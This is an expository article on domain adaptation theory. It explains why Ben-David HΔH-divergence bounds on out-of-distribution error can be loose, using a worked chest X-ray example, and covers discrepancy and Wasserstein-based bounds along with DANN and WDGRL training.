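# Why distribution-alignment bounds on out-of-distribution error can be loose, and how tighter Wasserstein bounds are built

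## Predicting a model's error on data from a new distribution

Most machine learning rests on the usually unstated assumption that a model will be used on data from the same probability distribution as its training data. If that holds, a test on held-out examples gives a fair estimate of the model's future error. Domain adaptation studies what happens when this assumption fails. In the version considered here, a researcher has labelled examples from an old distribution but only unlabelled examples from a new one, and wants to know how often the model will be wrong on the new one.

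The field's main theoretical answer is a family of inequalities that bound the error on the new distribution by the sum of the error on the old distribution, a distance between the two distributions, and a remainder that nobody can compute without labels from the new distribution. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe these terms as inevitable in the classic results. The inequalities are correct but can be of limited use, because the full sum often lies far above the model's actual error, while the part that researchers can compute may lie far below it.

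### One classifier, two hospitals

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using images that its own staff have labelled. A second hospital wants to use the network and has thousands of X-rays, but nobody there has labelled them. How often will the network be wrong there?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had labels for images from both the training hospital and other institutions, so they could measure how performance changed. They scored networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.802 on new images from the same hospital and 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).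 On images from Indiana it scored 0.756, which was not significantly worse than its score on the Mount Sinai images.

Newer networks can perform much better on new data. Five configurations in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, all trained on one large collection of X-rays, lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on two outside collections. But large drops still occur. *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* reports a network that scored 0.95 on children's X-rays from Guangzhou and 0.75 on a sample from a North American challenge set. A hospital without labels cannot tell in advance whether its drop will be small or large.

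Anyone who runs a model on data from a new distribution needs to estimate the model's error, usually before there are labels to measure it. Broad pretraining does not remove this need. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that large general-purpose models learn from a wide mixture of data, but that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state which new distributions it covers.

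The source domain S is the distribution that supplied the labelled training data, here pairs (x, y) of an image and its diagnosis at the first hospital. The target domain T is the distribution of such pairs at the second hospital, where only x is visible. Training picks a model h from a hypothesis class H, the set of all models under consideration, such as every possible setting of the weights in one network design. The source error is the probability that h gets a random source example wrong:

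ε_S(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from S.

The target error ε_T(h) is the same probability with (x, y) drawn from T. The first hospital can estimate ε_S(h) by holding back some labelled images, but the second hospital cannot estimate ε_T(h) this way.

A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes its prediction from those numbers. Researchers can measure the distance between domains on the raw images or on the representation, and with neural networks they usually choose the representation. But the representation can still vary with the hospital an image came from. In the features that Zech and colleagues examined, the hospital accounted for more variation than pneumonia did.

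### Covariate, label and conditional shift

In a simplified version of the problem, each X-ray has one feature, whether a shadow is visible on the lung, and h predicts pneumonia whenever there is a shadow. The table counts patients per 1,000. The top row is the source domain, and each row below it is a different possible target.

| Domain | Shadow, pneumonia | Shadow, no pneumonia | Clear, pneumonia | Clear, no pneumonia | Error of h |
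|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 8% |
| Target under covariate shift | 400 | 100 | 25 | 475 | 12.5% |
| Target under label shift | 480 | 20 | 120 | 380 | 14% |
| Target under conditional shift | 200 | 300 | 25 | 475 | 32.5% |

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but the conditional distribution of labels, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, shadows might appear on 50 percent of images instead of 20 percent, while pneumonia is still present in 80 percent of cases with a shadow and 5 percent of cases without one.

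Under label shift, the class proportions P(y) change while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose pneumonia rises from 20 to 60 percent of patients, but shadows still appear in 80 percent of pneumonia cases and 5 percent of the others. P(y | x) then changes too, because the share of patients with a shadow who have pneumonia rises from 80 to 96 percent.

Conditional shift, which Zhao calls concept shift, is a change in the relation between inputs and labels that new class proportions alone do not explain. In the bottom row, only 40 percent of shadows come from pneumonia, which could happen if many patients at the second hospital have scars from old tuberculosis.

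Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change, as they did between Mount Sinai and the NIH. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of images were labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the NIH images probably included many outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports was also more liberal in marking cases positive.

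Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold at each hospital so that it caught 95 percent of pneumonia cases. Its accuracy was then 61.7 percent at Mount Sinai and 18.4 percent at the NIH. If only the prevalence of pneumonia had differed, accuracy at the NIH would have been about 44 percent, because the network would have cleared 43.2 percent of patients without pneumonia, as it did at Mount Sinai. The rest of the fall must come from differences in the patients, the images or the labelling.

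*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader assumption that covers both covariate shift and label shift, noting that critics have found each alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks. A further complication can arise when only a selected group of patients has labels. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), researchers trained a prediction rule at one intensive-care hospital and estimated its error at three others. Estimates that corrected only for covariate shift or only for label selection could misstate the error when both problems occurred.

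### What unlabelled target data can settle

The second hospital in the toy example knows that 500 of its 1,000 images show a shadow. That count is the same in all three target rows of the table, but the error ranges from 12.5 to 32.5 percent. Without further assumptions, the error could fall outside even this range. If every shadow were harmless and every clear image came from a patient with pneumonia, the count would still be 500, but the error would be 100 percent.

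If the second hospital assumes covariate shift, it can compute the model's error on its own data by weighting each source example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for shadows and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for clear images. The 40 false alarms in the source then count as 100 and the 40 missed cases as 25, which gives a target error of 12.5 percent.

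If the hospital assumes label shift instead, it first solves 0.8π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.5 for the new share of pneumonia, π, which gives π = 0.6. It then weights each missed case by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each false alarm by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives an estimated error of 14 percent. Both calculations are sound and use the same data, but their results differ, and the hospital cannot tell from the images which one to use.

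Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the source distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target error only if, together with the researcher's assumptions about the shift, they uniquely determine P(y | x) in the target. They conclude that finding a classifier's target accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best target predictor.

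So how far can the data support each assumption?

- *Covariate shift.* Unlabelled data show that the inputs have changed, but they can never confirm that P(y | x) has stayed put. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call this a strong assumption that "cannot be verified statistically". The reweighting also needs overlap: every kind of input that occurs in the target must occur in the source too. If the second hospital has a scanner whose images resemble nothing at the first, the source labels carry no information about those images.
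- *Label shift.* Unlabelled data can sometimes refute it. Had the second hospital found shadows on 90 percent of its images, no value of π would fit, because even a ward full of pneumonia would show only 80 percent. A good fit does not prove label shift, as the table shows.
- *Conditional shift.* It can leave no trace at all. Suppose the second hospital finds 200 shadows per 1,000 images, exactly like the first, but only 80 of the 200 patients have pneumonia. The error of h doubles from 8 to 16 percent, and no statistical test on the images could raise an alarm.

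The opposite mistake is to assume that every visible change in the data harms the model's performance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models without labels, cites evidence from a large hospital time series that drift signals can react differently from the model's actual performance. Zhao advises checking, before naming a shift, whether the part that is supposed to stay stable plausibly does. This requires knowledge of the hospitals that the images alone do not provide.

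### What an upper bound guarantees

An upper bound on the target error is a number that the error will not exceed if the bound's assumptions hold. When researchers calculate the bound from finite samples, the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. An estimate, by contrast, is meant to be close to the target error and may be too high or too low.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested earlier estimators across many image benchmarks. The estimators were accurate on average, but when they were wrong they usually underestimated the error, and by more as the true accuracy fell, which is when a user most needs a warning. A bound guards against this only if every term in it is large enough. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that a method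 that underestimates the gap between domains produces a number that looks tighter but may lie below the true error, and so is no longer a bound.

People put these bounds to three uses, which need different things from them.

The most demanding use is to certify an error. A hospital that will accept at most 10 percent errors needs a bound below 10 percent, with every term either computed from data or covered by an assumption that it is willing to defend. Breitholtz and Johansson accordingly look for bounds that people can compute and that come close to the error in deployment, or are at least not vacuous. (A bound is vacuous when it is no lower than the largest error possible, here 100 percent.)

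A loose bound can still rank models or datasets correctly by error. Suppose two models have true target errors of 10 and 20 percent. Bounds of 110 and 120 percent are uninformative, since error can't exceed 100 percent, but they rank the models correctly. Bounds of 30 and 25 percent are valid and far tighter, but they rank the models wrongly. Evidence that a bound is tight is therefore not automatically evidence that it has predictive value, or vice versa.

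In practice, these bounds are most often used as training objectives. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) lists minimising an upper bound as one of two common strategies for lowering target error, the other being reweighting. The engineer trains the network to lower the source error and the measured distance together, without needing to know the value of the whole bound. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that the classic bounds motivated many such methods, although they are often intractable to evaluate and usually vacuous in real settings.

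The survey by Breitholtz and Johansson shows how far this use has replaced certification. Of the 25 bounds in the survey, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and none of the original papers computed the whole bound.

### Two complaints about looseness

Critics call these bounds "loose" for two reasons that have little to do with each other.

One criticism of the bound is that it can be high when the true error is low. X-ray technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of the image, and Zech and colleagues found that these markers often differed between hospitals. If two hospitals differ only in their markers, a network that doesn't use the marker has the same error at both, say 8 percent. But a model that uses only the marker can separate the hospitals perfectly, so a distance whose model class includes such a model takes its largest value, and the bound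 rises to 100 percent or more. Rosenfeld and Garg likewise criticize the classic distances because the bound is vacuous, whatever the true error, if some model in the class separates the two domains perfectly.

This is close to what happens with real X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and from the NIH. It also recognised about 96 percent of the images from Indiana, yet the pneumonia network from Mount Sinai did about as well on Indiana's images as on Mount Sinai's own. The pneumonia result is weak evidence, because the Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but it shows how a large distance between distributions can accompany a small loss in performance.

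The other complaint is that the measurable terms are small while the unmeasured term is large. In the earlier example, the second hospital finds the same 200 shadows per 1,000 images but fewer cases of pneumonia behind them. The distance between the two sets of images is zero and the source error is 8 percent, so the computable terms add up to 8 percent, but the true error is 16 percent. The full inequality still holds because it also includes the best joint error λ*, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. Here λ* is 24 percent, which raises the bound to 32 percent, but the hospital would need target labels to know this. If the second hospital's labels were the exact reverse of the first's, the true error would be 92 percent and the computable terms would still add up to 8 percent.

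A better distance can lower a bound that is too high, for instance by giving less weight to differences that do not affect the model's output. The main candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. If the sum leaves out a large hidden term, correcting it requires target labels or an assumption strong enough to replace them, because no distance between unlabelled inputs can supply that term.

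## How the Ben-David bound is built

### From data streams to domain adaptation

The distance in the bound comes from *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004), which describes how to detect a change in the distribution behind a stream of measurements by comparing a fixed window of old data with a sliding window of recent data. The obvious distance for this is total variation, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

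Ben-David et al. rejected total variation for two reasons. First, it is affected by differences that don't matter in practice. For example, two distributions can differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 and still lie 0.2 apart. Second, it can't be estimated reliably when the data can take infinitely many values, because no fixed sample size is enough to detect every pair of distributions that are far apart.

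The A-distance instead compares the two distributions only on a collection of sets chosen in advance. If that collection is simple enough, the sample size needed to estimate the distance does not depend on how many values the data can take. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can split in every possible way.

Two years later, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues) defined the sets using the hypothesis class H, with one set for each model, containing the inputs that the model labels 1. This produced the first version of the bound, but its proof has a gap. The proof applies the distance to the region where two models disagree, and that region may not be one that any single model labels 1. For instance, two thresholds on a line disagree on the interval between them, but a single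 threshold can only separate left from right. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the version used today, which defines the distance directly on the regions of disagreement.

### The statement

For two models h and h′, write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that they disagree on a random source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability on the target. The HΔH-divergence is

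d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|,

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit of the largest values) runs over all pairs of models in H. The factor 2 is a convention, and the bound removes it again by halving. So ½ d_HΔH is just the largest difference, between the two domains, in how often two models disagree. It lies between 0 and 1, and it needs no labels, because it compares models with each other and not with the truth.

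Let h* be the model in H that reaches the best joint error, so that λ* = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). Then every model h in H, however an engineer trained it, satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ*.

### The proof, and where it loses tightness

The proof compares h with the true labels through h*. It uses the triangle inequality for errors, which holds because if h is wrong on some input, then either h differs from h* there or h* is also wrong. The amounts of slack below are for two-class problems.

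1. *ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*).* This is the triangle inequality on the target. The slack is twice the probability that h is right on a target example where h* is wrong.
2. *ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + |ε_T(h, h\*) − ε_S(h, h\*)|.* This step moves the disagreement from the target to the source. It loses nothing if h and h* disagree at least as often on the target as on the source. Otherwise the slack is twice the difference.
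3. *|ε_T(h, h\*) − ε_S(h, h\*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T).* Nobody knows h*, so the proof replaces the one pair that matters with the worst pair in the class. The slack is the difference between them.
4. *ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).* This is the triangle inequality on the source. The slack is twice the probability that h and h* are both wrong on the same source example.

Chaining the four lines and collecting the two errors of h* into λ* gives the bound.

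The toy hospital under covariate shift shows how loose each line can make the bound. In it, the rule "shadow means pneumonia" has a source error of 8 percent and a target error of 12.5 percent. Let H contain the four possible rules for a single yes-or-no feature. The shadow rule has the lowest error of the four on both domains, so h* is h and λ* is 8 + 12.5 = 20.5 percent. Two rules that differ only on images with a shadow disagree on 20 percent of source images and 50 percent of target images, so the half-divergence is 30 percent. The bound is 8 + 30 + 20.5 = 58.5 percent, 46 points above the true target error.

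Of those 46 points, 30 enter at line 3 because the worst pair of models in the class disagrees at very different rates on the two domains, even though h and h* are the same model and never disagree. The other 16 enter at line 4, because h and h* make the same mistakes on 8 percent of source examples.

With finite samples the bound grows further. If v is the VC dimension of H and the researcher has m′ unlabelled examples from each domain, the theorem uses the divergence between the samples and adds

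4 √[(2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′],

after which it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. (Estimating the source error from labelled examples requires a similar correction.) The 2010 experiments used linear models with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled Amazon reviews per type of product. For 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05 the extra term comes to about 9.7, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The paper's own lemma would justify a 2 in place of the 4, but that still leaves 4.9. Getting the printed term down to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues say plainly that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they used the experiments to test the bound's qualitative predictions instead.

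### Why the divergence depends on the class

The 2010 paper also proves a bound with total variation in place of the HΔH-divergence. This bound has the defects that Kifer and colleagues had found. It is also needlessly strict, because if the hospital will only use models from H, a difference between domains matters only where those models can make errors.

A richer H makes the divergence stricter. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. The divergence between any two distributions is zero if H contains only the constant models "always 0" and "always 1", and it becomes total variation if H contains every measurable function.

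Using a very small class does not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital considers only the rules "always pneumonia" and "never pneumonia". The divergence, which the hospital can estimate, falls from 30 percent to zero. But λ*, which it cannot estimate, rises from 20.5 to 62.5 percent, because the better rule, "never", misses every case on both domains. The bound for "never" is 20 + 0 + 62.5 = 82.5 percent, while its true target error is 42.5 percent.

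With a rich class, by contrast, a single model that separates the domains, as with the X-ray markers, can make the divergence term so large that the bound is vacuous even without the other terms.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Searching over all pairs of models sounds hopeless, but the search is equivalent to a familiar task. Take equal numbers of source and target inputs, throw away any diagnoses, and train a classifier to say which domain each input came from. Let A be the region that it assigns to the target. It is wrong on source inputs inside A and on target inputs outside A, so its error is

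e = ½ [S(A) + 1 − T(A)], which rearranges to T(A) − S(A) = 1 − 2e.

The classifier with the lowest error, e, identifies the region whose probability differs most between the domains. The estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e). Half of it is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 1 when it is perfect (e = 0).

Suppose the domain classifier is wrong on 20 percent of inputs. Then the source and target probabilities of some region differ by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The half-divergence is at least that large, since a better classifier might find a region where the probabilities differ by more. For a model with a source error of 0.05, the bound is therefore at least 0.65 before λ* is added. If the best possible classifier were wrong on only 10 percent of inputs, the half-divergence would be 0.8 and the sum would be 0.85.

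A trained domain classifier gives only a lower bound on the divergence, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear models, so in practice people minimise a smooth substitute for the classification error. The 2006 paper already warned that this does not yield a valid upper bound on the target error. People also usually choose the domain classifier from H, but the theorem requires the region of disagreement between two models that best separates the domains, and a single model in H may not pick out that region. The finite-sample term covers neither problem because it corrects only for sampling error.

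The estimate can still be informative. In the 2010 experiments, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources, more distant sources led to higher target error, as the theory predicts. The curves of the approximate bound were similar in shape to the curves of measured error, but for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above ½, the error of a coin flip. The researchers left λ* out of the approximate bound, reasoning that a single list of positive and negative words should work for all products. Estimating λ* requires target labels, and someone with enough of those does not need to adapt a source model.

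### Other losses: the discrepancy distance

So far, a prediction has been either right or wrong. A hospital that predicts the length of a patient's stay needs to know how far off the prediction is. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to such cases by replacing "h and h′ disagree" with a loss L(h, h′), such as the absolute difference between the two predictions. Their discrepancy distance is the largest difference, between the two domains, in the average loss of one model relative to another:

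disc_L(S, T) = max |E_S[L(h′(x), h(x))] − E_T[L(h′(x), h(x))]|, over all h and h′ in H.

When L counts errors, this equals ½ d_HΔH. Like the divergence, it can be zero for two different distributions if no pair of models in H is sensitive to the difference.

Mansour and colleagues also proved a bound of their own. It uses two reference models in place of h*: h_S, the best model in H on the source, and h_T, the best on the target. In the notation used here,

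L_T(h) ≤ L_T(h_T) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc_L(S, T) + L_S(h_S, h_T).

Here L_T(h_T) is the lowest target loss in the class, and each of the other two L terms is the average loss between two models' predictions on source inputs. The proof requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, so it works for absolute error but not for squared error, which violates the triangle inequality.

This bound can be much tighter than the Ben-David bound, though neither is smaller in every case. If H contains a single model with the same error on both domains, that error appears three times in the Ben-David bound and once in this one. For the toy hospital, this bound is 12.5 + 0 + 30 + 0 = 42.5 percent instead of 58.5, because it avoids the double counting at line 4 of the proof. It still includes the 30 points from the worst pair, and some of its terms require target labels.

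### Why stronger assumptions about inputs do not remove the terms

The bound holds for a model trained only on source data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even an algorithm that also uses unlabelled target data is not guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift if only the divergence or only λ* is small. If both are small, the original bound guarantees success without assuming covariate shift.

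Ben-David et al. show that a small divergence is not enough, using points spaced at tiny, equal steps along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. H is the class of thresholds, so two models disagree on an interval. Every interval holds nearly the same share of odd points as of even points, and finer steps make the divergence arbitrarily small. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both domains, so none can have conflicting labels.

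Suppose the even points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so whatever model it returns, its target errors in the two cases add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. The exact theorem is that for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling on which the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. Only λ* separates the two cases. It is zero if the even points have label 0 and close to 1 if they have label 1.

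In the construction for a small λ*, the source covers the interval from 0 to 1 and the target covers only a short stretch at the end, say from 0.95 to 1. Source points have label 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where they have label 0. The target points again all have label 0 or all have label 1, and they alternate with the source points so that covariate shift holds. Whichever label the target points have, some threshold does well on both domains, with λ* at 5 or 10 percent. But the half-divergence is 0.95, and no algorithm can tell from the data which threshold to choose.

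This example also shows that reweighting source data to resemble the target can hurt as well as help. If the target labels are all 1, a model trained on the reweighted data makes no target errors, while one trained on the original source data gets every target example wrong. If the target labels are all 0, the results are reversed.

In the toy hospital example, reweighting gave the exact error under covariate shift because there were only two possible inputs and both were common in the source. Real X-rays almost never repeat. When no image appears in both samples, any labels are consistent with the covariate shift assumption. Giving the target points a very small weight in the source makes the domains technically overlap, but this does not help an algorithm with a limited sample.

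Ben-David and Urner later proved, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that substantial overlap is not enough either. Ben-David (2012) quantifies this result in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Even when every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and the algorithm knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect target model, the number of examples required can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

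These are worst cases, and they depend on labels that can change abruptly between neighbouring points. The 2006 paper considered a similar construction and judged that such examples do not occur in realistic tasks if the class is rich enough. Ben-David describes a related positive result in which copying the label of the nearest source example comes with a guarantee, given covariate shift, enough overlap and labels that mostly change where data are sparse. An assumption about how smoothly labels vary can therefore support a guarantee that covariate shift alone cannot.

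### From bound to training objective

The 2006 paper ended by proposing to learn a representation that makes the bound's measurable terms small. Its evidence came from a program that labels each word's part of speech, trained on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on biomedical abstracts. The researchers compared the original word features, a random compression of them, and structural correspondence learning, a method that describes each word by how often it occurs near words common to both domains.

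| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random compression nearly removes the distance between the domains, but it has by far the highest target error because it also destroys the information needed for tagging. The representation with the lowest target error has both a small distance and a small source loss. These results fit the theory, but three representations on one task are weak evidence.

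Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built the proposal into a neural network, known as DANN. From the network's representation of an input, a label predictor guesses the class and a domain classifier guesses the domain. With L_label for the predictor's loss on source examples and L_domain for the domain classifier's loss on both domains, training seeks

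min over the representation and label predictor of [L_label − μ · min over the domain classifier of L_domain],

where μ sets the relative weight of the two goals. The domain classifier tries to lower its own loss, while the representation changes so as to raise it. One extra layer lets ordinary training do both at once. This gradient reversal layer passes the representation to the domain classifier unchanged, but multiplies the training signal that comes back by a negative number. A change that would have made the domains easier to tell apart then becomes a change that makes them harder to tell apart.

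In the objective, L_label stands in for the bound's source error, and L_domain stands in for its 1 − 2e term, which shrinks as L_domain rises because a higher L_domain means a higher domain error e. Ganin and colleagues conclude that a model with low source error will perform well on the target once the domains are indistinguishable. By their theorem, this also requires λ* to be small, but the objective does not include λ*.

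The estimated divergence is also weaker here than in the theorem. L_domain can be high because the domains look alike or because the domain classifier is poor, and training rewards both equally. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) makes the related criticism that DANN's theoretical motivation ignores the architecture of the domain classifier, although the divergence is defined by a particular class of models.

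The 2006 theorem assumes a fixed representation, but DANN changes the representation at every training step. This also changes λ*, the lowest joint error that a model can reach using that representation. Zhao and colleagues show that λ* can rise while the measured distance falls to zero.

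## The Wasserstein version of the bound and where it loses tightness

The HΔH-divergence takes its largest value if two models in a class disagree on all target inputs and on no source inputs, however close the two domains are. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, depends on how far apart the domains are, so if every data point moves slightly, W1 is small even when the domains no longer overlap.

### Couplings and 1-Lipschitz functions

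A coupling is a plan that says how much mass goes from each source point x to each target point x′. It must use up the whole source distribution and produce exactly the target distribution. With d(x, x′) for the distance between two points,

W1(S, T) = inf over all couplings of the average of d(x, x′).

In the toy hospital, clear images are at position 0 and images with a shadow are at position 1. The source has 20 percent of its mass at position 1, and the covariate-shifted target has 50 percent. The optimal plan moves 30 percent of the mass from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest in place, so W1 = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A plan that sends half of the mass at each position to 0 and half to 1 also produces the target, but it moves mass an average distance of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

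The same number has a second definition. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most 1 per unit of change in its input, and

W1(S, T) = sup over all 1-Lipschitz f of (E_T[f] − E_S[f]).

For the hospital, f(x) = x gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Under any coupling, the difference between the two averages of a 1-Lipschitz function f equals the average of f(x′) − f(x), which can't exceed the average distance between x and x′. Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, and every coupling gives an upper bound. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest lower bound equals the smallest upper bound.

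Unlike total variation, W1 depends on the units of the features. If the two positions were 3 apart instead of 1, W1 would be 0.9, but total variation would still be 0.3.

### The bound for Lipschitz models

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound with W1 for models that output a score between 0 and 1, such as an estimated probability of pneumonia. Their theorem measures error as the average absolute difference between score and label, so a score of 0.8 for a patient with pneumonia counts as an error of 0.2. If the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever the score is above 0.5, every wrong diagnosis has an error of at least 0.5, so the share of wrong diagnoses is at most twice the average error.

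The theorem assumes that every model in H is K-Lipschitz, which rules out a model that jumps straight from 0 to 1. The proof has three steps:

1. For two models h and h′, the gap |h − h′| is 2K-Lipschitz. Between two points, each score changes by at most K times the distance, so the gap changes by at most 2K times the distance.
2. Dividing the gap by 2K gives a 1-Lipschitz function. By the second definition of W1, ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′) ≤ 2K · W1(S, T).
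3. With h′ = h*, the two triangle inequalities from the Ben-David proof give

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K · W1(S, T) + λ*.

In the toy hospital, the score that is 0 for clear images and 1 for shadows has K = 1. The bound is 8 + 60 + 20.5 = 88.5 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the Ben-David bound and a true target error of 12.5 percent. The 30 points above the Ben-David bound come from step 1, which allows for two scores that change at the maximum rate K in opposite directions. Here the gap between two scores can change by at most 1 from one position to the other, but the factor 2K allows a change of 2.

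The inequality in step 2 holds for every pair of models, including the pair with the largest difference. That largest difference is the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues, with the absolute difference as the loss. The discrepancy distance is therefore at most 2K · W1, so for the same class and loss, the Wasserstein bound is never lower than the Ben-David type of bound that uses the discrepancy. W1 is easier to compute, though, because it doesn't require a search over pairs of models.

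### Where the constant goes in the kernel version

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, had already proved a bound that looks tighter:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + W1(S, T) + λ*.

This formula has no K because its assumptions set K to 1. Redko and colleagues use a kernel, which maps each input x to a point φ(x) in another, often infinite-dimensional, space. They measure the distance between inputs x and x′ as the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), and they assume that the loss is a linear function of φ(x) with a norm of at most 1. Such a loss is 1-Lipschitz in the kernel distance. If its norm is M instead, the distance term becomes M · W1, so a steep loss requires a large M just as a steep score requires a large K.

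The proof also takes an unnecessary step from the maximum mean discrepancy to W1. Before that step, it has already bounded the change in error by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the average φ(x) in the source and in the target. Redko and colleagues show in a later survey that this discrepancy never exceeds W1 in the same kernel distance, so a bound that stops at the maximum mean discrepancy is at least as tight under the same assumptions.

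Any bound of this kind needs some limit on how steeply the loss can change. In *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) give an example in which the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a model has zero loss below 1 and loss α from 1 upwards. Take α = 100 and move the top 1 percent of the mass, between 0.99 and 1, up to 1. The average loss rises from 0 to 1, but W1 between the two distributions is only 0.00005. They prove that if the loss has Lipschitz constant L, the worst average loss within a Wasserstein ball of radius r exceeds the average loss on any other distribution in the ball by at most 2Lr.

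### Feature scale and training on W1

If an engineer divides all features by 10, shadows in the toy hospital sit at position 0.1 and W1 falls from 0.3 to 0.03. To make the same predictions, the score must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, so K rises from 1 to 10. The product 2K · W1 stays at 0.6. In general, shrinking the features by a factor c divides W1 by c and multiplies the required K by c, so a small W1 is hard to interpret without K on the same scale.

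This matters for WDGRL, the training method that Shen and colleagues built on their bound. It resembles DANN but replaces the domain classifier with a critic, a network that assigns a number to each representation. With L_label for the loss of the label predictor on source examples, training seeks

min over the representation and label predictor of [L_label + μ · max over the critic of (average on source − average on target − γ · penalty)].

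The penalty is the squared difference between the critic's slope and 1. Training applies it at source points, target points and random points on the lines between them. In the experiments, the critic took five training steps for each step of the representation and the label predictor.

The objective includes an estimate of W1 but not K. The penalty fixes the critic's slope, but nothing comparable limits the label predictor's. The network can therefore lower the objective by shrinking its representation and enlarging the next layer's weights, which leaves every prediction and the theoretical bound unchanged. Shen and colleagues argue that engineers usually regularise a network's weights, so K "will not be too large". Regularisation discourages large weights, but it doesn't provide a value of K to use in the bound.

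The critic also doesn't give a certified distance. A 1-Lipschitz critic cannot overestimate the distance between two samples, but the penalty only discourages steeper slopes, so a trained critic may overestimate or underestimate it. Any coupling of the samples gives an upper bound, because the average distance between the points it pairs is at least the Wasserstein distance.

W1 does have an advantage as a training signal. For two distributions that each sit on a single point, a distance θ apart, total variation is 1 for every θ above zero, so it doesn't change as the points get closer. W1 equals θ, so it shrinks with the distance. Shen and colleagues argue that DANN's training signal fades when the domain classifier separates the domains perfectly, while the signal from W1 does not.

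Their results are consistent with this. The table gives each method's average accuracy over twelve source–target pairs in each collection, using the method's best result from a search over settings.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Object images |
|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| DANN | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Matching covariances (CORAL) | 82.2% | 90.8% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.2% | 92.0% |
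| WDGRL | 82.4% | 92.7% |

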